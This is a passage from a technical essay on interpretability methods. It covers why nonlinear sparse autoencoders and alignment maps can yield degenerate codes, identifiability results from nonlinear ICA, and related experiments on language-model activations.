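An L1 penalty has a simpler weakness, which is that it depends on the scale of the latents. If the encoder multiplies every latent by 0.001 and the decoder multiplies them by 1,000 before doing anything else, the reconstruction and L0 stay the same, but L1 becomes a thousand times smaller. A factor smaller than 0.001 would bring L1 as close to zero as we like, so the penalty has no influence on the code. Even an encoder that copies every coordinate of the activation, with no zeros, can have an L1 close to zero.

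In a linear decoder, holding the columns at length one prevents this, as the first section explained. With more layers, every matrix needs the same rule, because any of them could do the amplifying. *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too* (Abraham, 2025) applied it to every matrix in the decoder, but the latents can still shrink to a limited extent. Suppose that a latent's column in the first matrix has 0.5 for each of four hidden units, and that all four units have the same direction of length one in the second matrix. A latent of 1 then adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 times that direction, so the latent can shrink to half the size it would need in a linear decoder. With m hidden units, the gain can reach √m, about 39 for the 1,536 units in the smaller of Abraham's two deep designs. The latents share the hidden units, so they cannot all have this gain at once.

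Lu and colleagues show that the same rescaling defeats any smooth sparsity penalty with its minimum at zero. They say that adding nonlinear layers to the decoder generally does not fix this unless something restricts the weights. Their general loss includes a penalty on the model's squared weights, but the penalty is less effective when the decoder is deeper. A single matrix has to grow a thousandfold to amplify a code by 1,000, which multiplies its squared weights by a million. Three matrices can produce the same amplification by growing tenfold each, which multiplies their squared weights by only 100.

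Counting the active latents avoids the problem, since shrinking a latent doesn't switch it off. Lu and colleagues therefore exempt TopK encoders from this criticism, but object that TopK makes the loss discontinuous and gives every input the same number of active latents, however complex the input is. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, replace the usual penalty with one that doesn't change when a latent shrinks.

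### One latent that rescales another

Fixing the overall scale and counting the active latents still leaves room for a code that changes a latent's scale from one input to the next. Suppose that an activation is z₁ times one direction plus z₂ times another, and that z₁ and z₂, neither of them negative, are the causal variables. The rescaled code replaces

(z₁, z₂) with (z₁/(1 + z₂), z₂)

and the decoder multiplies the first latent by one plus the second before it adds up the directions. Reconstruction is perfect. The first latent is zero exactly when z₁ is zero, so L0 is the same for every input.

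For example, (2, 3) becomes (0.5, 3). If a researcher sets the second latent to zero to find out what the second variable does, the decoder multiplies 0.5 by 1 instead of 4, so the first variable drops from 2 to 0.5. Any change in the network's output could then come from either variable, even though the researcher changed only one latent.

An L1 penalty makes matters worse, because it is 5 for the original code and 3.5 for the rescaled one. L1 is lower for the rescaled code whenever both variables are active, and stronger mixing lowers it further. Dividing by 1 + 10z₂ instead of 1 + z₂, for example, gives about 3.06. The L0 penalty is the same for all these codes. Any positive function of z₂ could replace 1 + z₂, and the next section relates this freedom to a more general result about nonlinear models.

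The usual rules about scale don't help either. The first latent keeps its original value when z₂ is zero, so each latent can have the same maximum in the rescaled code as in the original. Limiting steepness doesn't help because, if both variables stay between 0 and 3, raising either latent by 1 never moves a variable by more than 4. The encoder and decoder are smooth throughout this range, so the arguments against packing don't apply.

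Lu and colleagues consider an idealised autoencoder that reconstructs perfectly with as few nonzero latents as possible. They say that if the steepness of the encoder and decoder is bounded, the number of nonzero latents will generally match the dimension of the manifold that the data lie on. This would rule out packing but not the rescaled code, which uses the right number of latents, two for a two-dimensional surface, but gives them the wrong meanings.

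Training could also reach the rescaled code gradually. Starting from the original code, even a slight division by z₂ lowers L1 if the decoder adjusts to match, so gradient descent has a slope to follow, which it lacks for the digit-interleaved code. The decoder needs to multiply two latents, which a small ReLU network can approximate over a limited range. Of the codes in this section, I would most expect an unconstrained autoencoder to learn the rescaled code.

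### What deep sparse autoencoders learn in practice

There is little direct evidence on whether training produces these codes. Lu and colleagues tested deep autoencoders on artificial data with a known structure. They used random neural networks to generate four curved manifolds in a 100-dimensional space, two of them five-dimensional and two ten-dimensional, with 200,000 points on each. They trained autoencoders with 60 latents, a deep encoder and a two-layer decoder, and counted the latents active on each manifold. All the designs reconstructed the data with negligible error.

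| | Manifold 1 | Manifold 2 | Manifold 3 | Manifold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True dimension | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Active latents, L1 penalty | 20 | 26 | 39 | 29 |
| Active latents, logarithmic penalty | 15 | 28 | 39 | 31 |
| Active latents, TopK with k = 10 | 10 | 12 | 18 | 19 |

None of these autoencoders represented a manifold with fewer latents than it has dimensions, and in the worst cases they used more than five times as many as they needed. Each count includes every latent that is active anywhere on the manifold, so a TopK autoencoder with ten active latents at a time could use 18 or 19. Autoencoders with linear decoders and the same penalties also used too many, with between 7 and 11 active latents on flat four-dimensional subspaces.

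This suggests that ordinary training does not produce extreme packing, at least with a small decoder and penalties weak enough to keep the error negligible. It is not evidence for or against the rescaled code, because a count of active latents cannot show whether changing one of them would change two variables. L0 is also hard to measure in some deep autoencoders. On images of handwritten digits, Lu and colleagues found no clear gap between active and inactive latents under an L1 penalty, while the logarithmic penalty, which rises more steeply near zero, produced one.

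Local minima, solutions that no small change can improve even though a better one exists elsewhere, may be part of the difficulty. Lu and colleagues prove that there can be very many of them in a simplified model, where the decoder has d fixed perpendicular directions and learns only a scale w for each. The problem then splits into d separate ones. In each, the latent z and its scale w can both be zero, or they can multiply to roughly the right value. Near zero, the product wz is so small that turning the latent on increases the penalty more than it reduces the error, so the latent can get stuck there. With two possible outcomes for each direction, some activations lead to 2^d local minima, or 1,024 for ten dimensions. The theorem covers common penalties, including L1 and L0, but it assumes a linear decoder, so we can't use it to count the local minima of a deep one. Lu and colleagues propose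 a modified variational autoencoder as a remedy.

Few experiments have tested deep decoders on the activations of language models. Lu and colleagues used a linear decoder for the language-model part of their study. In the most direct experiment, Abraham trained autoencoders on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with ordinary dense layers on either side of the sparse one. With 12,288 latents and one extra layer on each side, the deep autoencoder reconstructed activations better than a standard one at the same number of active latents. This was expected, because the deeper design can represent more functions.

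Abraham then compared a standard autoencoder with two deep ones, which had one and two extra layers, respectively, in both the encoder and decoder. All three had 24,576 latents, of which 128 could be active at a time. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent from examples of text that activated it, and another tried to predict from the explanation when the latent would be active on new text. The deep autoencoders scored at least as well as the standard one, and slightly better when the task was to predict whether a latent was active anywhere in a passage. However, more depth tended to leave more latents permanently inactive, which may have affected the scores. Abraham therefore does not claim that deep latents are more interpretable.

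The result is still evidence that extra layers don't scramble the latents beyond recognition. Abraham suggests a harmless explanation, that the extra layers merely group features that occur together and separate them again in the decoder. But these scores depend on when a latent is active. Every latent in the rescaled code is active on the same inputs as in the original, so the scores could be just as high. Switching off latents and observing the model's behaviour would be more informative, but Abraham leaves that for future work. Dooms and colleagues restrict their autoencoder to quadratic functions because they expect unlimited flexibility to lead to trivial solutions. They too leave causal tests of their latents for later.

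*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses a more flexible encoder and decoder. One language model describes an activation in words, and another reconstructs the activation from the description. The code is text, so L0 and L1 don't apply, but training still rewards reconstruction. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) identifies a degenerate solution in which the description repeats the text that produced the activation. A decoder that can imitate the original network could rebuild the activation from this quotation. The text would serve as an index, as in a lookup table, but the method would also work on new inputs because the decoder would recompute the activation instead of retrieving it. We would learn nothing from the quotation about what the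 network had computed from the text.

Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*, a summary of the original work, reports that the descriptions became more informative as reconstruction improved. Bazzani and Mossing found that this held early in training but not throughout. They trained 12 such autoencoders on the activations of Qwen3-8B, using four recipes, and tracked several measures of how much the descriptions revealed. Every measure improved sharply in the first 100 steps. Over the next 400, reconstruction kept improving, but two measures declined. One was how often a description mentioned a plausible method for a maths problem that the model had answered without showing its work. The other was how well the descriptions revealed when a passage of prose was written. Some measures kept rising, including recovery of a secret word that a model had been trained to hide.

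Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the decline may occur because longer training replaces useful information with information that improves reconstruction more. They do not show that the descriptions became more like quotations. Even so, the decline is the closest thing in these experiments to a direct observation of the problem, since the same training that improved reconstruction made some of the descriptions less useful.

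## Why reconstruction and sparsity leave nonlinear variables undetermined

The rescaled code reconstructs every activation perfectly and has the same L0 as the original, so neither more data nor longer training would make an autoencoder more likely to learn the original. Statisticians call this lack of a unique best solution a failure of identifiability. Over several decades they have worked out which extra assumptions prevent it, but few of those assumptions fit language model activations well.

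### What identifiability means

Suppose that each activation depends on hidden variables c = (c₁, …, c_n) through an unknown function, x = g(c). Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, call a method identifiable if, given enough data, it provably recovers the hidden variables up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. In symbols, every encoder that achieves the lowest possible loss must satisfy

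E(g(c)) = PSc

where the matrix P reorders the variables and the diagonal matrix S multiplies each one by a nonzero constant. Work on nonlinear models often lets each variable also pass through an invertible function of its own, since a latent that holds the cube of one variable still responds to nothing else.

Linear identifiability is weaker, requiring only that E(g(c)) = Ac for some invertible matrix A, so every latent may be a weighted sum of all the variables. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving the knife beside it. If one latent mixes the two positions, the robot can't use it to move the cup alone, even though the latents together contain both positions.

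### Every invertible map gives another solution

Take any encoder E and decoder D, and any invertible function φ from codes to codes. A new encoder can apply E and then φ, and a new decoder can undo φ and then apply D. The reconstruction is the same for every activation:

D(φ⁻¹(φ(E(x)))) = D(E(x))

Each invertible map φ turns a solution with encoder E and decoder D into another solution, (φ∘E, D∘φ⁻¹), with the same reconstruction error. The sparsity penalty rules out only those φ that increase the penalty.

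With a linear decoder, this is often enough. The new decoder must also be linear, so φ can only form weighted sums of latents, and those tend to fill in zeros. If φ replaces the first latent with z₁ + z₂, the code (0, 3) becomes (3, 3) and its L0 rises from 1 to 2. A nonlinear decoder also allows the φ that produces the rescaled code. That φ changes a code only when both latents are active, so it never fills in a zero. L0 can therefore help determine which variables are active on an input, but it doesn't constrain how their values mix when they are active together.

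A different penalty on the codes would not solve this. Suppose that, whenever two variables a and b are both active, they are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Let φ leave a code unchanged if either latent is zero. Otherwise, φ treats the code as a point in the unit square and rotates it around the centre, (0.5, 0.5). Points within 0.3 of the centre turn by about 37 degrees, the angle falls to zero between 0.3 and 0.4 from the centre, and points further out don't move. This twist preserves area, so the points remain evenly spread and the two latents remain independent. L0, the average L1 and any other penalty that averages over codes therefore stay the same.

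But each latent now responds to both variables. For a = 0.7 and b = 0.5, the code is (0.66, 0.62). If b rises to 0.6, the code becomes (0.60, 0.70). Conversely, raising the first latent from 0.66 to 0.76 raises a by 0.08 and lowers b by 0.06.

### Independent sources

The classical version of this problem is independent component analysis (ICA), which tries to recover hidden sources from their mixtures by assuming that the sources are statistically independent. If the mixing is linear, whether this works depends on the sources' distributions. Two independent Gaussian sources of equal variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same after any rotation, so the data don't determine the original axes. Two independent, uniformly distributed sources of equal variance form a square, and rotating the square makes its coordinates dependent, because when one coordinate is near a corner, the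 other can take only a narrow range of values. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews such results, in which non-Gaussian sources make the linear problem identifiable.

Nonlinear mixing removes this advantage. In *On existence and uniqueness of solutions in nonlinear independent component analysis*, Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1998; longer version 1999) showed that there are always infinitely many solutions if the mixing function is unrestricted, and they constructed families of them. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) summarises the idea: for any two variables, one can construct a function of both that is independent of the first.

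Height and weight are a simple example. They are dependent because tall people weigh more on average. Suppose we replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. At every height, these percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so they are independent of height, and we can recover weight from height and percentile together. We could also keep weight and replace height with its percentile among people of the same weight. In both pairs, the variables are independent and reconstruct the data, so we cannot use independence to determine whether height or weight is a true source. Requiring non-Gaussian sources doesn't help either, because we can give a variable any continuous distribution by stretching it.

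Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version in which every latent depends on every variable. For any set of two or more independent variables with a joint density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve their distribution and mix all of them almost everywhere. One way to build such a map is to stretch each variable until it is Gaussian, rotate, and undo the stretching. Observing only x gives no basis for choosing between the original variables and the mixed ones. Variables that are often exactly zero have no density, so the theorem doesn't directly cover sparse codes, but the twist shows that the same problem arises whenever two such variables are active together.

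Locatello and colleagues leave open whether the task can be solved, since real data may have structure that a well-chosen model can exploit. The assumptions have to restrict the model enough that training settles on particular variables, and they have to be true of the data for those variables to be the right ones.

### Twelve thousand autoencoders without labels

They also tested how much such assumptions achieve in practice. They trained six kinds of variational autoencoder, each with a different extra term meant to encourage independent latents, on seven image datasets with known true factors. Every model had the same architecture and ten latents. Using six strengths for the extra term and 50 random seeds per setting, they trained 12,600 models and scored them on six measures of disentanglement, or how well the latents separate the true factors.

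The random seed and the strength of the extra term seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Locatello and colleagues found no reliable way to pick good models without labels, even when they reused settings that had worked on another dataset. The extra terms made randomly sampled codes less correlated. But researchers normally use the average code for each input, and for most methods these averages became more correlated as the extra term grew stronger. An extended version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), adds that measures of disentanglement do not always agree, so even with labels it can be unclear which model is best.

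These models were trained for independence rather than sparsity, so the scores don't transfer to sparse autoencoders. But it is also difficult to choose between training runs of sparse autoencoders. If two nonlinear autoencoders have equal loss but different latents, we can't use the loss to choose between them.

### Adding a label or a clock

*Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* restores identifiability with an extra observation for each data point, such as a class label or the time. The sources must be independent of one another among data points that share a label, and their distributions must differ enough between labels.

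The twist shows why this works. It preserves an even spread of points, so the latents stay independent. Now suppose each text comes from either a forum or a news site, and the variable a tends to be higher in news. The news points are then denser towards the right of the square. The twist turns this pattern inside the disk but not outside it, so the latents are no longer independent in the news data. A false solution has to keep the latents independent for every label, and with enough variety among the labels, only maps that reorder and stretch the variables do so. Time can help in a similar way if the sources' distributions drift or each source depends on its own past.

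For a language model, labels such as the source of a text or the previous token are easy to find. Independence is harder to satisfy, because features such as "mentions Paris" and "is about France" tend to occur together within almost any source of text.

Rewarding independence can favour the wrong code when the causal variables are dependent. Suppose z₁ = (1 + z₂)w, where w is independent of z₂. Then z₁ and z₂ are dependent, but the rescaled code replaces z₁ with z₁/(1 + z₂) = w, so its latents are independent. A loss that rewards independence would favour the rescaled code, and a label wouldn't prevent this if the relation between z₁ and z₂ held under every label. If z₁ and z₂ were independent instead, the same loss would correctly penalise the rescaled code.

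### Counting the coordinates a variable touches

Another approach assumes that each true variable affects only a few coordinates of the data x. It can then look for the solution whose decoder has a Jacobian with the fewest nonzero entries. The Jacobian is a table of slopes, with a row for each coordinate of x and a column for each latent. An entry is zero if a small change in that latent leaves that coordinate unchanged.

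Zheng and colleagues restate a 2022 condition called Structural Sparsity, under which such a search can succeed in nonlinear ICA. It requires that, for every variable, some group of coordinates all depend on it and share no other variable. If one coordinate depends on A and B and another on A and C, then A is the only variable that affects both. Moran and colleagues proved in 2022 that a model is identifiable under a related restriction, in which the decoder computes each coordinate from only a few latents.

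This condition excludes the rescaled code in the simplest case. Let z₁ be the first coordinate of x and z₂ the second. With the original code, each latent affects one coordinate, so the Jacobian has two nonzero entries. With the rescaled code, write w₁ and w₂ for the latents. The decoder computes x₁ = w₁(1 + w₂) and x₂ = w₂, so the second latent affects both coordinates. At the code (0.5, 3), the two Jacobians are:

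| | Original, first latent | Original, second latent | Rescaled, first latent | Rescaled, second latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of x₁ | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Slope of x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The rescaled code has three nonzero entries, more than the original, so minimizing the count selects the original. The count doesn't rule out the digit-interleaved code, because its single latent affects two coordinates and so gives two entries, the same number as separate latents. The theory excludes this code only by assuming that the functions are smooth and that there are as many latents as variables.

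The argument against the rescaled code depends on the choice of coordinates. Suppose the two features instead have directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Each variable now affects both coordinates, so all four entries of the original Jacobian are nonzero. At the same code, the rescaled Jacobian has columns (2.4, 3.2) and (−0.5, 1). Its four entries are also nonzero, so counting nonzero entries no longer favours the original.

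Language models are probably closer to this second case. Under superposition, a feature direction typically has a nonzero component in nearly every coordinate. Any group of coordinates then shares all the variables, so Structural Sparsity fails. A change of coordinates could give each feature its own coordinate only if there are no more features than dimensions, and finding that change would amount to finding the features. Structural Sparsity is more plausible for neurons just after a ReLU, because the ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, but the polysemantic neurons in the first section show that features overlap there too.

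The mixing in the rescaled code is still visible in any coordinates, because the effect of one latent depends on the value of the other. Additive decoders, which a later section covers, do not allow this dependence.

### Pairs of inputs that differ in a few concepts

Joshi and colleagues' sparse shift autoencoder encodes the difference between the activations for two inputs, using as few latents as possible. In their example, the phrases "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" each involve five concepts but differ in only three. The researcher needs pairs in which some concepts stay fixed, but doesn't have to know which ones.

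The proof assumes that activations are linear in the concepts, so a difference between activations is a weighted sum of the concept changes. The encoder and decoder are also linear, apart from constant offsets. Perfect reconstruction then recovers the concept changes up to an invertible matrix, and sparsity narrows that matrix to one that only reorders and rescales them.

For example, suppose there are three concepts and each pair of inputs changes two of them, with every combination equally common. The correct latents have an average L0 of 2. If the first latent instead holds the sum of the first two changes, it also becomes active when the second and third concepts change, so L0 for those pairs is 3 and the average rises to about 2.33. The theorem requires that, for each concept, the pairs that leave it fixed together change all the others. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously,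 so that changes cancel only by coincidence. The activation must have at least as many dimensions as there are changing concepts, so the theorem doesn't allow superposition among them.

On the last layer of Google's Gemma 2 2B, Joshi and colleagues matched latents to known concepts and measured the average correlation, where 1 would be perfect recovery. The shift autoencoder's advantage was largest on artificial word pairs with correlated concepts, where it scored 0.90, compared with 0.58 for Google's published sparse autoencoder and at most 0.55 for standard ones trained on the same data. On four more realistic datasets, it beat the best standard autoencoder by only 0.01 to 0.07. A supervised linear probe scored at least 0.90 on three of the four, while the shift autoencoder ranged from 0.62 to 0.82.

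In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tested shift autoencoders on sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. The autoencoders were among the best of the unsupervised methods, and their scores held up when two of the concepts became strongly correlated in the training data. But one concept was often spread over many latents, and across the methods tested, changing a single latent often affected several concepts. Even when a latent correlates well with a concept, editing it may therefore change other concepts too.

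The theorem does not extend to nonlinear decoders, but the idea might. Suppose z₁ stays at 2 while z₂ falls from 3 to 0. The original code goes from (2, 3) to (2, 0), so one latent changes. The rescaled code goes from (0.5, 3) to (2, 0), so both change. A penalty on the number of latents that change would therefore favor the original code over the rescaled one, regardless of the feature directions. It would not rule out the digit-interleaved code, which has only one latent.

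Finding the pairs is harder. We can change one word in a prompt, but we can't easily tell how many of the network's intermediate variables change with it.

### When networks encode variables linearly

Most of these difficulties are avoidable if the network stores its variables linearly, because a linear decoder is then enough. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, asked when training should produce linear storage. In their model, hidden variables c determine an input, which an encoder network converts into an m-dimensional activation x. A linear readout U then predicts a class label from x. They assume that the input contains all the information in c, that the encoder is continuous, and that training reaches the lowest possible loss. They also assume that the true probability of class y is proportional to exp(w_y · c), where w_y is a vector of weights for that class.

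The weights may respond to fewer directions than there are variables. Zhou and Klindt write n′ for the number of independent directions in c that affect the class probabilities. If the activation has at least n′ dimensions, their Theorem 4.1 gives

x = Ac + ν(c)

where A is a matrix of rank n′ and the readout ignores ν(c). The proof compares classes. The logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is a weighted sum of the variables in the true model, and a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates in the network. With enough dimensions, the best network matches the true probabilities exactly, so these sums must agree for every pair of classes. The part of the activation that the readout uses must therefore be linear in the variables.

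The remaining part, ν(c), can be any continuous function because it does not affect the prediction. An autoencoder that reconstructs the whole activation would still have to model ν(c), so reconstruction error could favour a nonlinear decoder even where the network uses only linear features.

Theorem 4.2 shows that when activations have fewer than n′ dimensions, the best encoder is nonlinear in all but special cases. A linear encoder with too few dimensions maps at least a line of variable settings to the zero activation. The network must then make the same prediction for all of them, although the true probabilities usually vary along the line. Zhou and Klindt show that a nonlinear change to the encoder would lower the loss.

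To test this, they set n′ to 8, used 64 classes, and compared a linear encoder with a neural network that had three hidden layers, using activations with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 dimensions. The nonlinear encoder predicted better when the activation had fewer than 8 dimensions, but both encoders matched the true probabilities almost perfectly at 8 or more. The result held for exponential, Gaussian and spherical distributions of the variables, over ten random seeds. The spherical case goes slightly beyond the theorem, because points on a sphere don't fill a region of space as the theorem requires.

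These theorems depend on n′, which can be much smaller than the number of features, so a language model with more features than dimensions does not necessarily need nonlinear features. In another experiment, 16 variables affected the labels through only 8 weighted sums, so 8 dimensions were enough. Because at most three variables were active at a time, a linear code could still distinguish them. When Zhou and Klindt ran dictionary learning on these activations, the recovered variables had an average correlation of about 0.86 with the true ones if one variable was active at a time, and noticeably less if more were.

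Theorem 4.2 also does not apply to the variables that sparse autoencoders assume. If most variables are exactly zero on every input, their possible values lie on lower-dimensional slices of the space instead of filling a region. The theorem also concerns activations that feed directly into a linear readout, as in a network's last layer, so it has little bearing on intermediate layers.

Where the theorem does apply, a nonlinear autoencoder couldn't recover all the variables. A continuous encoder from n′ dimensions to fewer must give some different settings of the variables the same activation, for the same reason that a continuous code for a plane cannot fit into one latent. The autoencoder could reconstruct that activation perfectly but couldn't tell which setting produced it. Zhou and Klindt's theorems therefore include no case in which a nonlinear autoencoder is both necessary and sure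 to find the variables.

### Recovery without reconstruction

Even when the code is linear, the matrix A still has to be undone. Zheng and colleagues' method, DSReg, undoes A without a decoder. It builds on models that learn to predict the representation of one observation from that of a related one, such as an adjacent moment in a video. An earlier theorem shows that if the true variables are independent Gaussians that evolve in a simple, steady way, the best representation is a rotation of those variables. The rotation can't be determined from the representation's distribution, because a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions is unchanged by rotation.

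Zheng and colleagues look for it in how the observations depend on the representation. Suppose one variable controls an object's position and another its colour, and they affect different coordinates of the observation. A latent that mixes the two affects both sets of coordinates. DSReg therefore picks the rotation that makes the observations depend on as few latents as possible. In practice, it samples points, fits a local linear regression around each to estimate the slopes, and minimises the sum of the slopes' absolute values.

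DSReg needs a weaker condition than Structural Sparsity. No two variables may affect exactly the same set of coordinates, and their effects must not cancel exactly. For example, scene lighting affects every pixel, including all those that depend on an object's position, so no group of pixels isolates position, and Structural Sparsity fails. DSReg can still separate the two because lighting also affects pixels that position does not. In simulations, it recovered the variables almost perfectly even when their sets differed by only one coordinate. When two variables affected identical sets, it found the plane they shared but could not separate them. On encoders trained on images, it did about as well as a rotation fitted with the true labels.

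All of these tests used simulated or rendered data. DSReg searches only among rotations, which excludes the rescaled code. This protection depends on the assumption that the representation is already linear in the variables, with one latent for each. Features in superposition violate that assumption. If we took a language model's activations as the observations, dense feature directions would also make every variable affect the same set of coordinates, and DSReg fails in that case.

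Variables might differ more clearly in their effects on the network's outputs. For example, a variable for Arabic script should mainly affect the probabilities of Arabic characters, and other variables should affect other tokens. Zheng and colleagues do not test this on a language model.

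## Why passing an intervention test is not enough

Good reconstruction doesn't show whether a nonlinear code is useful or degenerate, so researchers can also change the latents and see what happens to the network's output. If a latent holds a causal variable, changing the latent should have the same effect as changing the variable. This is a reasonable test of an existing code, but a poor one when researchers train the code to pass it, because a flexible invertible map can produce a latent that passes the test for a variable the network never uses.

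### Copying a value from one input to another

In the equality task from the first section, the hypothesised algorithm answers "true" if P (whether a equals b) and Q (whether c equals d) agree. An interchange intervention takes two inputs, a base and a source, and copies a variable's value from the source into the base.

Suppose the base is a triangle, a triangle, a circle and a square, so P is true and Q is false. The source is a circle, a square, a triangle and a triangle, so P is false and Q is true. The answer to both inputs is "false". If we copy P from the source into the base, P and Q are both false, so they agree and the algorithm answers "true". A network that also answers "true" after the copy cannot just be repeating its answer to one of the inputs.

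To make the same copy inside a network, we need to know where the network stores P. A layer with two neurons might store P along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and Q along (−0.8, 0.6), with 1 for true and −1 for false. The base activation is then (1.4, 0.2) and the source activation is (−1.4, −0.2). Copying the first neuron from the source into the base gives (−1.4, 0.2), which is −0.68 along P's direction and 1.24 along Q's. Both variables have changed sign, so they still disagree and the network answers "false". But if we first rotate the coordinates to line up with the two directions, the base becomes (1, −1) and the source (−1, 1). Copying the first coordinate then gives (−1, −1), which rotates back to the activation (0.2, −1.4). P and Q are now both false, so the network answers "true", as the algorithm predicts.

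The rotation is one example of an alignment map, an invertible function φ from activations to coordinates in which each hypothesised variable is meant to have its own block. An interchange intervention on the network applies φ to a base activation and a source activation, copies the variable's block from source to base, applies φ⁻¹, and runs the remaining layers on the result. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. With two equally common answers, guessing gives an IIA of about 50%.

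Researchers usually don't know the right rotation in advance, so Geiger, Wu and colleagues find it with distributed alignment search. They choose an algorithm, a layer and the size of each block, and start from an arbitrary rotation. For each training example, they draw a base and a source, make the copy, and compare the network's output with the algorithm's answer. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to reduce the disagreement, while the network's weights stay fixed. Finally, they measure IIA on new pairs of inputs.

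The search is supervised, since it receives the algorithm's answer for every copy. With a small network and a rotation, there is little risk that it memorises those answers. A rotation of 16 coordinates has only 120 free parameters, far too few to memorise the answers to the 1.28 million copies that Sutter and colleagues used for training in their version of the experiment. But the definition of an alignment map allows any invertible function, not just a rotation.

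### A map that supplies the answer

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger et al.) describes a circuit that computes P and, separately, computes the final answer R directly from the four inputs. The output is a copy of R, so changing P while leaving R alone does not change the output.

Let true be 1 and false be −1, so that R = P × Q and therefore Q = P × R. The map

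φ(P, R) = (P, P × R)

turns the two stored values into P and Q. It is invertible, because applying it a second time restores the original pair. For the base input above, the circuit stores P = 1 and R = −1, and φ gives (1, −1). Copying P = −1 from the source gives (−1, −1). The inverse map turns this into P = −1 and R = 1, so the circuit answers "true", exactly as the algorithm predicts. The same happens for every other pair of inputs, and for copies of Q, so IIA is 100%.

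The map passes the test because φ⁻¹ changes R whenever we change P. The map itself combines P with Q, and the circuit only reads out the result. A rotation couldn't do this because the new value of R is a product, which no weighted sum followed by a threshold can reproduce. The example therefore needs a nonlinear map, though a very simple one is enough.

### Theorem 1

Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map nearly always exists. If five assumptions hold, then for any network and any algorithm for the same task, some invertible alignment map makes the network respond to every interchange intervention as the algorithm does (Theorem 1). These interventions may copy only values that arise from some input, possibly after other interventions of the same kind.

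The proof first gives every activation that can occur new coordinates, any one of which identifies the activation. This is an extreme version of the packing in the digit-interleaved code, because every coordinate contains the whole input. The coordinate for P therefore determines P, and the spare coordinates determine everything else.

Now suppose we copy P's coordinate from a different activation. The resulting combination does not belong to any input, so φ⁻¹ can send it to any activation that isn't already taken. The proof defines φ⁻¹ to send it to one for which the later layers happen to give the algorithm's answer, so φ⁻¹ is in effect a lookup table of the right answers. Such an activation is always available, because uncountably many activations produce each answer and only countably many are taken.

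The assumptions are mild, but each is open to some objection.

The proof assumes that *the inputs are countable*, meaning that we could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. Text and digital images are countable, but the equality task in these experiments takes 16 real numbers as input. Computers store numbers with finite precision, which makes these inputs countable but also makes the number of possible activations finite, so the argument that uncountably many activations are spare fails. A single coordinate may also have too few possible values to identify every input. A 32-bit number has about 4 billion possible values, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token texts. Larger blocks could ease this problem, but the proof as written applies to idealized networks with unlimited precision.

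One assumption is that *no layer loses information*, so different inputs always produce different activations. Narrow layers and ReLUs can violate this. Sutter and colleagues prove that it almost surely holds for transformers with random weights, assuming exact arithmetic and counting the activations at all token positions together. But training can make the surviving information very hard to use. In the third layer of their trained equality network, the closest activations with the same P and Q were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest that differed in P or Q were 0.015 apart. The activations still distinguish the shapes, but a small amount of noise could erase the differences.

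*Every output is reachable from every layer*, meaning that some activation there produces it. A language model with many more tokens than dimensions may have tokens it can never rank first, although Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that this is rare. A more serious objection is that the activation may look nothing like those that real inputs produce, in which case the network gives the predicted answer through a route it normally never takes. Makelov and colleagues had already described such "interpretability illusions" for linear subspaces, where an edit works by activating a parallel pathway. Wu and colleagues replied that these illusions may come from how the edits are evaluated.

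*The order of computation matches.* The network needs a coordinate for each variable in the algorithm, with later variables in later layers, and at least one spare coordinate in every layer. An algorithm with 50 sequential steps doesn't fit into a three-layer network, so "any algorithm" means only those that meet these requirements.

Sutter and colleagues assume that the network solves the task, arguing that there is little point in explaining how a network does something it can't do. Taken literally, this assumption requires the right answer on every input, which few trained networks achieve. Their experiments suggest that the assumption matters less than it seems, because alignment often succeeded even when it didn't hold.

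Theorem 1 proves only that a suitable map exists. A map that amounts to an infinite lookup table would matter little if training could never find anything like it.

### Trained, untrained and failing networks

Sutter and colleagues repeated the equality experiment to see what training finds, using a network with three layers of 16 neurons that solved the task almost perfectly. They compared three kinds of alignment map. The identity map leaves the neurons as they are and assigns some of them to each variable. The linear map is an orthogonal matrix, which can rotate or reflect the coordinates. The nonlinear map is a reversible network. In its usual form, this network splits a vector into two halves and repeatedly adds a learned function of one half to the other. Subtracting the same function undoes each step, so the map is exactly invertible however complicated the functions are.

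The identity map generally did worst. The linear map worked well in the earlier layers, but its IIA dropped substantially in the third, both for the algorithm with P and Q and for one that computes only P before the final step. We would conclude from the linear map alone that P is in an accessible form early in the network but not later. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, the drop disappeared, and IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The conclusion about where P is therefore depended on the choice of map.

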